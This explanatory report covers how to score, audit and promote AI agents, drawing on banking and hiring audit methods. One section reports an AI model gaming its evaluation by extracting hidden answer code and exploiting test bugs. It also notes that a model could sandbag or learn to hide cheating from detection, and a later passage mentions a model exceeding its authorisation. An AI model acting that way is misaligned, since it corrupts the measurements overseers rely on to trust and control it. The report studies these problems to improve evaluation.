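If the clerk corrects 3% of the real drafts and catches 12 of 40 seeded errors, the estimated error rate is 0.03 / 0.30, or 10%. With only 40 seeds, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from 18% to 45%, so the agent's error rate could be from about 7% to 17%. That whole range is above the 5% limit, so the retailer would still know not to promote the agent.

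The seeded mistakes have to be about as hard to notice as the real ones. If the retailer plants $9,000 refunds for pairs of socks, the clerk will catch them all and the estimate of d will be too high. A clerk who knows about the seeds may also check more carefully. That helps the retailer, but the measured catch rate may not hold after the seeding stops.

### When an agent cheats on its test

When a good score brings a reward, someone, sometimes the agent itself, may find a way to raise the score without doing better work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses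 a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
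| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon, so here too the missing results aren't missing at random. METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review.

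These results don't show that high stakes caused the cheating. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often it occurs. Training is another possible cause, since it rewards a model for satisfying a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether models shift towards what a grader prefers, with mixed results. In one comparison, two models from OpenAI's o3 line shifted towards the grader, while GPT-5.5 moved slightly the other way. A model could also deliberately underperform if a high score would lead to restrictions, so a low score isn't proof that the model lacks a capability.

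If a developer trains a model against the cheating it detects, the next test will show less cheating, but the model may simply have learned to avoid detection. An outside evaluator who sees the model only before release can't tell whether it cheats less or hides it better. For this reason, METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and would worry more about a future model that showed much less of it. OpenAI detected and reported this misbehaviour, which METR takes as a good sign about some of the company's practices, including its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning and its extensive monitoring of internal use.

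### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers have their own reasons to improve a score. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by asking users to choose the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 in a single month before it released Llama 4.

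Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the winner's score, and readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many variants were tested. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 Arena points, the best score would be about 20 points too high. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argues that the real effect is smaller. It estimates about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the inflation to disappear as new users vote. An extra 11 points would imply that a model wins about 51.6% of votes against an equally good rival, instead of 50%.

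LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the bias, provided that users keep rating the same model that was published. If more than ten models were in private testing at the same time, it plans to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive after the release. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that limit private variants and don't allow scores to be withdrawn. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports 27 private variants, but attributes them to "one provider".

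A high rank also brings more data. LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often, to improve the experience for users. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this benchmark uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. But a developer that receives more of the users' questions can at least study what users ask for.

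Once LMArena removes a model from its comparisons, the model gets no more votes against newer rivals, so its rating becomes less reliable. LMArena had removed 205 of 243 public models without notice, although its official list of removed models contained only 47. It has promised to mark retired models clearly.

### Fake reviews for agents

When agents from different companies do business, there may be no employer to record their work. The ERC-8004 protocol lets people register agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and rate other people's agents there. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

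| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. A shared source is evidence of coordination but not proof, because strangers may also get their first funds from the same place. There were other signs of coordination, such as groups of accounts that moved from agent to agent and gave the same scores and labels. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a completed task.

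The protocol's own summary is a plain average, and it puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

The agent with the most feedback has 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower its average to zero. Even if the protocol allowed only ratings from 0 to 100, one extra rating of 100 could bring the median agent's average to 90. Submitting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70.

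Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues didn't examine whether anyone lost money by trusting these scores. They recommend accepting a rating only with proof of a real transaction, replacing the average with a median, and limiting how much one reviewer or group of related accounts can contribute. Proof of a transaction is the most useful of these, although an attacker could still buy a cheap service from an accomplice and review it.

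### A review scheme that expects gaming

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes a system of reviews and promotions for personal assistants that assumes some claims of success will be false. An agent starts with permission only to read, and can earn permission to draft, to send messages, and to run code or use paid services. At the highest level, it can spend money and sign or delete things, but only if its owner approves each action. An agent's reputation is a moving average of its review results, from 0 to 1. It needs a reputation of at least 0.7 to send messages and 0.8 to run code. Any verified incident demotes it automatically.

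Several parts of the scheme make the score harder to game. Unverified claims count for less than verified results. The system chooses audits at random, because an agent that could predict them could make false claims about everything else. It also verifies some tasks whose results never affect promotion or resources. If the agent does much better on the tasks that count than on these, it is probably optimizing for the score.

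With several independent checks, Su argues, the share of claimed successes that are false can't exceed

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

where each s is the probability that one check catches a false claim. Three checks that each catch half would give a limit of 12.5%. The limit holds for agents that truly succeed at least half the time, but not for all weaker ones. Take an agent that succeeds on one task in ten and always claims success. If the checks catch half of its false claims, 82% of the claims that survive are false, not 50%. Checks that share a blind spot would also catch less than the formula assumes.

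In Su's simulation, a bonus for claimed success barely changed the true success rate (54.7%, compared with 54.4% without it), and a third of the claims were false in both cases. With the full scheme, 81.1% of tasks succeeded and 11.5% of the claims were false. But the simulated agents respond to rewards because they are programmed to, and the full scheme also gave them larger models for tasks that justified them. The experiment with real models, 240 runs on 60 tasks, is more informative. Describing rewards in the prompt had no detectable effect, while extra resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100% at 4.8 times the cost. The study gives no evidence that real agents work harder to be promoted.

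The scheme has its own feedback loop, because a better reputation also brings a larger computing budget. More computing can improve an agent's work, which raises its reputation again, so one lucky review could lead two equally good agents to increasingly different reputations. A guaranteed basic budget limits the harm to the unlucky agent. The owner would still need to test both with the same budget to learn whether one is better.

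### Comparing the remedies

The remedies repair different parts of the data, so one can't stand in for another.

| Remedy | What it provides | Main cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow runs | Results for agents without work | Computing and marking | Missing replies from real customers |
| Random assignment | Comparable work for every agent | Some customers get the weaker agent | Wrong marks |
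| Adjustment for difficulty | Comparable scores from existing records | Noisier scores | Differences nobody recorded |
| Verified outcomes | Marks based on what really happened | Staff time and delay | Unequal work |

The retailer should verify outcomes first, because the other remedies all depend on correct marks. It could draw 200 of each month's 10,000 refunds at random, after the agent has issued them, and have someone examine each one thoroughly. At an invented price of $5 per refund, this costs $1,000, a fifth of what the retailer saves by dropping the routine checks. An agent with a true success rate of 86% would produce about 28 errors in the sample, enough to be obvious. But the sample is too small to distinguish a 99% success rate from 98%, because the agent would make about two errors at the first rate and four at the second, so the retailer would have to combine several months.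 Chiu and colleagues suggest that if perfect checks cost nothing, clients wouldn't need reputations and agents would compete on price alone. Checks on refunds are neither perfect nor free, so the retailer will still need scores.

Random assignment doesn't have to mean equal shares. The retailer can go on sending most disputed refunds to agent A, as long as chance plays some part and the software records the probabilities. B received each disputed refund with a probability of 20% and each simple one with a probability of 80%. Dividing each result by its probability makes a disputed refund count five times and a simple one 1.25 times. B's expected score on all 200 requests is then

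(80 × 0.92 × 1.25 + 20 × 0.72 × 5) / 200 = 82%

This matches the figure from the adjustment for difficulty, but here the retailer needs to know only the probabilities, not what made the refunds hard. Small probabilities produce large weights and noisy scores, and a probability of zero leaves no results to weight. The retailer could avoid zero probabilities by giving even its lowest-scoring agent 1% of the requests, about 100 a month, with a clerk checking every draft.

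## Audit methods from banking and credit

Lenders faced most of these problems long before AI agents were scored. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, its scores become less accurate as its customers change, and the staff who build a scoring model have reasons to judge it favorably. Banks and their regulators developed routine checks for these problems. The retailer could run most of them on records it already keeps, but some need far more cases than it has agents.

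### How US banks review their models

From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Even an accurate model can carry a high risk if the bank uses it for something it wasn't built to do. Five of the practices in SR 26-2 have an obvious counterpart for agents:

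| Practice | What a bank does | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Objective experts with the standing to force changes criticise the model | Give someone outside the agent's team the power to block a promotion |
| Conceptual soundness | Reviewers examine the design, assumptions and choice of data | Check that the test refunds and the grader suit the job |
| Outcomes analysis | Analysts compare the model's output with what then happened | Compare the test score with audited live refunds |
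| Ongoing monitoring | Staff check whether new products, clients or market conditions have made the model less accurate | Watch for new kinds of request and new model versions |
| Model inventory | The bank keeps a record of its models and their risks | List every agent with its version, permissions and latest score |

Conceptual soundness is the hardest of these to assess for a language model, because nobody can determine its reasoning by inspecting its billions of parameters. SR 26-2 states that for some models, comparing them with other models is more practical than examining the theory. Assessing an agent therefore relies much more on outcomes analysis.

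The guidance also covers risks that several models share. If the retailer's refund agent, address agent and LLM judge all use the same supplier's model, one faulty update could make both agents worse and the judge more lenient on the same day. An inventory would reveal this dependence, which can't be seen from three separate scores.

SR 26-2 is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with assets above $30 billion. The law firm Orrick compared it with its predecessor in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and found that it omits the earlier detailed discussions of backtesting, manual overrides and benchmarking, along with much of the emphasis on separate reporting lines for validators. At the same time,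 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). So detailed federal guidance no longer covers several of the credit-scoring methods below, although they are established practice in the industry.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that runs a refund agent must use its general risk management to determine suitable controls.

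### Arguments over extending the guidance to agents

Many people considered the 2011 guidance too prescriptive, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rules designed for predictable statistical models slowed the careful introduction of language models. A technical objection is that an agent can answer the same input differently on the next run, and its supplier can change the model without notice. A conventional credit model gives the same answer to the same application until the bank changes it, so a validation can remain useful for months.

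The same article argues that the regulators should have replaced the old rules for AI instead of just removing them. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When agents pass work to one another, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools they can use. Neither article measures how many bad decisions such reviews prevent.

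Regulators have since moved towards covering agents. In October 2026, regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down agents, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. It creates no new requirements for banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that examiners may sort each use of AI into one of four risk tiers using seven factors, including the system's autonomy and whether its actions are reversible. The framework also notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes.

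Another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), says that a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By that reasoning, the retailer's refund agent needs a new review when it moves from drafting to paying, even if its software stays the same.

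Independent review, comparison with outcomes and an inventory don't depend on how a model works, so it makes sense to apply them to agents. Annual validation wouldn't transfer as well, because the retailer may be running a different agent by the end of the year.

### Ranking and calibration

Credit analysts ask two things of a score. It should rank good borrowers above bad ones, which they call discrimination, and its predictions should match the real default rates, which they call calibration. Suppose the refund agent attaches to each draft its own estimate of the chance that the refund is right. The clerk then checks 1,000 drafts, with these invented results:

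| Agent's estimate | Drafts | Expected to be right | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 588 (98%) |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 255 (85%) |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 50 (50%) |

Lenders usually report discrimination as the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for LLM judges, or as a Gini coefficient:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

The Gini is 0 for a score that ranks at random and 1 for a score that ranks perfectly. ("Gini" also refers to a separate measure of how unevenly agents share a market.) Here the AUC is 0.83 and the Gini is 0.66, so the estimates separate right refunds from wrong ones fairly well.

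Their calibration is worse, since all three groups had more errors than the agent predicted. The AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the estimates. If the true error rate for the "99%" drafts were 1%, as the agent predicted, there would be only about a 2% chance of finding 12 or more errors in 600 drafts. Not checking these drafts would save the retailer $0.50 on each, but 2% of them are wrong and a wrong refund costs $50, so the errors would cost an average of $1 per draft. The retailer can keep the ranking and replace the agent's estimates with the observed rates, then test the new estimates on later drafts.

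The same tests can assess the gate, with agents in place of drafts. Suppose the retailer has promoted 12 agents, of which nine later met the standard and three didn't. There are 27 ways to pair a good agent with a bad one. If the good agent had the higher test score in 20 of them, the AUC is 0.74. With so few agents, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to the maximum of 1, so the score might be no better than a coin toss. A lender with thousands of defaults would get a much narrower interval.

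### A change in the mix of work

A score can also lose its value because the applicants change. Lenders check for this with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of cases in group i when the bank built or tested the model, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the retailer tested its agent on a mix of 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard refunds, and live requests are now 30% easy, 30% medium and 40% hard. The index is

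(0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) + 0 + (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40/0.20) ≈ 0.102 + 0 + 0.139 ≈ 0.24

By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.10 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large change that needs action. This shift falls just short of 0.25, although the share of hard refunds has doubled. A PSI of 0.25 doesn't correspond to any particular loss of accuracy.

The same shift in mix affects some agents' scores more than others. An agent that gets 99% of easy, 95% of medium and 80% of hard refunds right would fall from 94.0% to 90.2%, while one with rates of 95%, 94% and 93% would fall from 94.3% to 93.9%. The PSI is 0.24 for both, and it would also be 0.24 if the mix moved in the opposite direction. The first agent could then be promoted because its work had become easier. A PSI alarm is therefore a reason to recalculate the score with the new mix before promoting or demoting an agent.

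The conventional levels don't account for sample size either. If the retailer compares two samples of 100 requests sorted into three groups, an unchanged mix will produce a PSI above 0.10 about 8% of the time. With ten equal groups, the rate rises to more than 80%. With 10,000 requests a month, even a PSI of 0.01 would reflect a real change, though probably not an important one.

The retailer must also define "hard" by features of the request, such as a split shipment or a disputed delivery. If it called a refund hard because the agent got it wrong, a decline in the agent's performance would look like an increase in hard requests.

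### When managers overrule the score

Loan officers sometimes approve an applicant who scores below the cutoff or refuse one who scores above it. Lenders record the reason for each of these overrides and compare the resulting loans with those approved based on the score.

Suppose 30 agents have passed the retailer's gate over several years, and six of them fell short in service. Managers also overrode the gate to promote eight agents that had failed it, and five of those fell short. If the agents the managers promoted were as good as those that passed the gate, a result at least this bad would occur only about 3% of the time. The retailer should then make overrides harder. If all eight had done well, it should find out what the managers had noticed and add that to the test.

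When a manager refuses to promote an agent that passed the gate, the retailer has no results to assess, which is another case of selective labels. The retailer can still count these refusals. If managers overrule half of the gate's decisions, its calculated error rates no longer describe how the retailer promotes agents.

### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders use reject inference to estimate whether refused applicants would have defaulted. The simplest method assigns refused applicants the default rate of accepted applicants with the same score. Other methods raise that rate by a factor the analyst chooses, because refused applicants are probably riskier.

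Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have the same score. A bank's loan officers accept 600 of them, and 30 (5%) default. If the other 400 would also have defaulted at 5%, the rate for the whole group is 5%. But if the officers had noticed warning signs that nobody recorded, the refused applicants might have defaulted at 15%, which would make the rate for the whole group 9%. The bank's records can't show which rate is correct, because that would take repayment data from the refused applicants, who never received loans.

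The bank could instead lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it accepted 100 of the 400 and 15 defaulted, the 95% interval for their default rate would be roughly 9% to 23%, which excludes 5%. The bank would have ten more defaults than it would expect from 100 ordinary loans. Past overrides are a poor substitute because the officers picked those applicants for a reason.

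The retailer faces the same gap when it considers raising the agent's limit from $100 to $500. It could assume that the agent's success rate on refunds of $50 to $100 also holds for larger ones, but those may be harder because larger orders contain more items and may attract more fraud. The retailer could instead send the agent a random 2% of the requests between $100 and $500, and have the clerk check each decision before any money goes out. A random trial is much cheaper for the retailer than for the bank, because the bank has to lend the money to find out whether the borrower will repay it.

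### Champion and challenger

A lender with a new scoring rule often keeps the old one (the champion) for most applicants and randomly assigns a small share to the new one (the challenger). It keeps that share small to limit the damage if the challenger is bad.

The retailer could give a new version of its agent 10% of its 10,000 monthly refunds. If the new version succeeded only 86% of the time, it would make about 140 wrong refunds that month, costing $7,000, compared with $70,000 if it handled every request. Unlike a shadow run, the trial also includes customers' replies to the new agent.

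Giving the challenger a small share of refunds makes the comparison less precise. If the champion's true success rate is 99% and the challenger's is 98%, a month's trial with a 10% share would detect the difference about 60% of the time, and only if someone verified all 10,000 refunds. An even split would detect it about 98% of the time but expose five times as many customers to the challenger. The retailer could start at 10% and move to an even split once it had ruled out a disaster.

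Lenders may have to wait a year or more to see which loans default. The retailer can finish a trial much sooner because wrong refunds can show up within days. It must keep both versions fixed during the trial.

### The Basel traffic light

Banking also has a demotion rule with published error rates. A bank must hold capital, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses, against its trading risks. It may calculate the amount with its own model if the model passes a backtest, which compares past forecasts with what happened. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sets out the test in its standard *Internal models approach*.

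Each day the model produces a value-at-risk figure, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and place the model in the green zone for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

A sound model should average 2.5 exceptions a year. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives a 10.8% chance that it will have five or more and so leave the green zone. The amber zone starts at five because that is the first count where the probability of having that many exceptions or fewer reaches 95%. The false-alarm rate is above 5% because that probability includes models with exactly five exceptions, which are already in the amber zone.

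The figures come from the binomial distribution, so they apply equally to an agent that must be right 99% of the time and has 250 randomly chosen refunds audited. The Basel tables imply these chances of landing in each zone:

| True success rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
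| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold because no threshold could pass nearly all sound models and still catch all the unsound ones that matter. Three zones let the response match the strength of the evidence. In the amber zone, the bank keeps its model but must hold more capital. The basic multiplier in the capital formula rises from 1.50 to 1.70 at five exceptions and reaches 1.92 at nine. In the red zone, the multiplier rises to 2.00, or the supervisor may forbid the model's use.

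The increases are meant to bring the model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days, so the extra capital should make up the difference. The retailer could apply this idea with the clerk's time. If an audit finds an error rate of 2%, a clerk who checks a random half of the refunds and catches every error would bring the rate of uncaught errors down to 1%. For an observed error rate e, the share to check is

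1 − 0.01/e

| Errors in 250 audited refunds | Bank's multiplier | Share of refunds the clerk checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | None beyond the audit |
| 5 | 1.70 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 58% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 69% |
| 9 | 1.92 | 72% |
| 10 or more | 2.00, or loss of the model | All |

A false alarm then costs some of the clerk's time, while the agent keeps part of its autonomy.

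An earlier version of the rules, the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, requires banks to count their exceptions every quarter over the previous 12 months. As with the retailer's monthly tests, repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Even if supervisors checked only once a year, a sound model would have about a 44% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in five years. The calculation also assumes that days are independent, but exceptions cluster in a market crisis, and an agent's errors may do the same when an order database fails. The committee accepted these limits because it preferred a clear but imperfect rule to pure judgement.

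The rules also prevent a bank from improving its result by losing data. If a day's profit or the model's forecast is missing, that day counts as an exception. An agent's owner should likewise count a refund with no usable record as a failure.

### How a trading desk loses its model

The later rules in *Internal models approach* also test each trading desk separately. A desk must stop using its model to calculate its capital requirement if, in 12 months, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. It then uses the standardised approach, which regulators prescribe. The desk keeps trading because the bank has this replacement ready, just as the retailer needs clerks in reserve.

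If the days are independent, a sound model has about a two-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit of 12. But a model that covers 95% of days, and so has five times as many exceptions as it should, stays within that limit about 52% of the time. On its own, the limit would be far too lenient for refunds. The desk must also meet the 97.5% limit and pass a second kind of test, and the three zones still apply to the whole bank.

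The second test checks whether the risk model values the desk's positions in the same way as the bank's main pricing systems. For each of the last 250 trading days, the bank calculates two profit figures for the same fixed positions, one from each system. It compares them in two ways:

- The rank correlation shows whether the two systems agree on which days were good and which were bad. It must be above 0.80 for green, and below 0.70 is red.
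- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of profits. It must be below 0.09 for green, and above 0.12 is red.

A desk that scores red on either measure loses its model. To get it back, the desk must reach green on both measures and meet the limits on exceptions over the previous 12 months. A desk in the amber zone keeps its model but is subject to a capital surcharge.

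The equivalent for an agent would be to run the same refunds through the test environment and the live system and compare the results. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and found that most of the largest prediction errors came from the surrounding software. If the two environments disagree, the retailer should repair the test before using the score to judge the agent.

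Supervisors can make an exception when a shock causes accurate models to fail at many banks at once. The retailer could do the same if an outage hit all its agents on one day, but it should restrict the agents until the outage is over. It should also define in advance what counts as an outage, so that it doesn't make exceptions for ordinary bad weeks.

### Reasons for a refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the main reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the act, normally gives the lender 30 days after a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons must be specific, so a lender that refuses someone over a low score must name the factors that lowered it, such as missed payments or a short credit history, and can't just say that the score was too low.

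A lender must give applicants the reasons for its decision, even if it uses a model too complex to explain easily. This duty comes from a statute and its regulation, so the withdrawal of the old model guidance in April 2026 didn't remove it. The OCC's November framework also states that AI doesn't change banks' legal obligations, according to Greenberg Traurig.

No such law protects a demoted agent, but the people who run it need the same information. A developer can't work out what to repair from "Success rate below 97%". A more useful record would show that version 14 made 11 errors in 250 audited refunds, that eight involved split shipments, and that in those eight the agent refunded the whole order when only one parcel was missing. It would also include the grader's version, the rule that triggered the demotion, the person responsible for reviewing it, and the test the agent must pass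 to regain its permission.

With that record, a manager can check whether the eight refunds were really wrong or whether the grader had misread the policy. If the developers later fix the handling of split shipments, the manager knows which cases to include in the new test. In a traditional credit scorecard, every factor adds or removes points, so the lender can see the reasons for a score. An agent's score usually has no such breakdown, so someone has to sort the failures by hand. They should use the transaction records to do this, because an agent's own account of why it failed may be wrong.

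A lender must give reasons only for unfavourable decisions. The retailer should record its promotions as carefully as its demotions, because a false promotion harms it far more than a false demotion.

### Where loans differ from agents

Banks can usually agree on what counts as a default, such as a payment more than 90 days late. But whether a refund was right may depend on how someone reads the policy, so the retailer has to audit the marks before it can run any of the tests above.

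Credit models also learn from many thousands of borrowers, who mostly default for separate reasons. A company may have only a dozen agents, and several may use the same language model and fail in the same way. Credit audit methods work much better for testing individual refunds than for testing the gate as a whole.

The most serious difference is how often agents change. If the supplier updates the model every two weeks and the retailer audits 200 refunds a month, each version gets only about 100 audits. When the Basel zones are recalculated for 100 cases, the amber zone starts at three errors. An agent with a true success rate of 97% would then stay in the green zone 42% of the time, compared with 12.8% for 250 cases. Combining the audits of several versions would give a larger sample, but the previous version's good results could mask a decline in the new one.

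A bank waits a year for 250 trading days, but the retailer receives 250 refund requests in less than a day. At the invented price of $5 per audit, a complete backtest of each new version would cost $1,250. The retailer should spread those audits over about a week, since a single day may not include a slow database or a rush of returns. Until the backtest is finished, the clerk should check the new version's other refunds.

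## Audit methods from hiring and employment

Employers who test job applicants can compare the scores with later results, as banks do in a backtest, but they may also have to provide evidence that the test is related to the job, which psychologists call validity. A score can be consistent without being valid. If the retailer gave its refund agent 10,000 spelling questions, the agent would get nearly the same score every time, but the retailer would learn very little about how the agent handles refunds.

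### Three kinds of evidence

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how an employer can defend a test that some groups pass less often than others. The employer may rely on content, criterion-related or construct evidence, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008).

Content evidence shows that the test is a representative sample of the work. The retailer would list the kinds of refund the agent will handle, note how common each is and what a mistake costs, and check that the test covers them. It can do this before the agent issues any refunds. But this evidence rests on experts' opinions of the tasks, and it doesn't show that agents with high scores do better work. The Guidelines also don't accept it as the main support for a test of a general trait such as intelligence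 or common sense. By that standard, the retailer couldn't justify promoting an agent for its score on a set of hard puzzles by saying that the puzzles measure "reasoning".

Criterion-related evidence is a correlation between test scores and a measure of job performance, called the criterion. The retailer would test a group of agents, audit their live refunds a month later, and see whether the agents with higher scores made fewer mistakes.

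Construct evidence shows that the test measures an underlying trait and that the trait matters for the job. One such trait is an agent's tendency to stay within its authorisation, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on it. An evaluator would have to show that different tests of this tendency agree, that they don't just measure general ability, and that agents with low scores exceed their authorisation more often in real use.

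Three US associations for education and psychology jointly publish testing standards, which treat evidence about a test's validity as support for one particular use of its scores. A benchmark may be good enough for choosing between two models and still not justify letting the higher-scoring one pay refunds unsupervised. The standards also consider how test-takers arrive at their answers. If an agent copies a fix from a project's version history, its score is poor evidence that it can write one.

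### Errors in the test and in the work record

Psychologists usually express random error through the reliability coefficient (the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences). The standard error of measurement is

SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

The scores in the retailer's 100-refund tests had a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.36, so the SEM is 5 × √0.64, or 4 points. The formula for pass-or-fail tasks gave the same figure, but the SEM also works for scores that aren't success rates. Suppose an LLM judge rates the agents' explanations out of 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 12 points across agents and a reliability of 0.84. The SEM is then 4.8 points, and the difference between two agents has a standard error √2 times as large, or 6.8 points. Two agents would have to be about 13 points apart before the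 retailer could rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

Measurement error also makes a good test look like a poor predictor. The attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the work record)

If the retailer audits 400 live refunds from each agent, the work record has a reliability of 0.69. Even if the test measured the quality that matters in service perfectly, so that the true correlation was 1, the observed correlation would be √(0.36 × 0.69), or about 0.50. A 500-refund test would raise it to 0.71.

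The retailer can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation. An observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. A vendor might advertise that figure, but it describes a test without error, which nobody can run. The retailer has to promote agents on the scores it actually gets, so it should correct only for errors in the work record, which gives 0.40/√0.69, or 0.48.

Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer should first determine whether a criterion-related study is feasible, including how many people it would need. Most owners of agents are likely to find that they have too few. With 12 agents, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.79. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, the retailer would need about 47 agents.

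### When only promoted agents have a work record

The problem gets worse because the agents that failed the gate never did the work. The agents that passed all have fairly high scores, and this narrower range shrinks the correlation, an effect called range restriction. If the correlation is 0.50 among all candidates and the retailer promotes the top half, it should expect a correlation of 0.33 among the promoted agents. If it promotes only the top fifth, it should expect 0.26. A manager might then scrap a useful test because it seems to predict nothing among the promoted agents.

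If r is the correlation among promoted agents and u is the standard deviation of all candidates' scores divided by that of the promoted ones, the standard correction is

corrected correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

When the retailer promotes the top fifth, the standard deviation of the scores falls from 5 points to about 2.3, so u is about 2.14. Setting r to 0.26 gives back 0.50.

The correction assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter at every score, and that the score alone decided which agents were promoted. The last assumption fails if managers overruled the gate. The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 12 promoted agents and an observed correlation of 0.26, the corrected value could be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.91.

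An employer can't easily hire applicants who failed the test just to find out how they would have performed. But the retailer can give every candidate the same shadow refunds and correlate its test score with how well it handles them, so the retailer doesn't have to rely on the correction.

### Setting a cut score

A cut score is the lowest score that passes. In the Angoff method, which testing bodies often use for professional exams, experts imagine a barely acceptable candidate and estimate that candidate's chance of success on each task. The sum of these estimates is the cut score.

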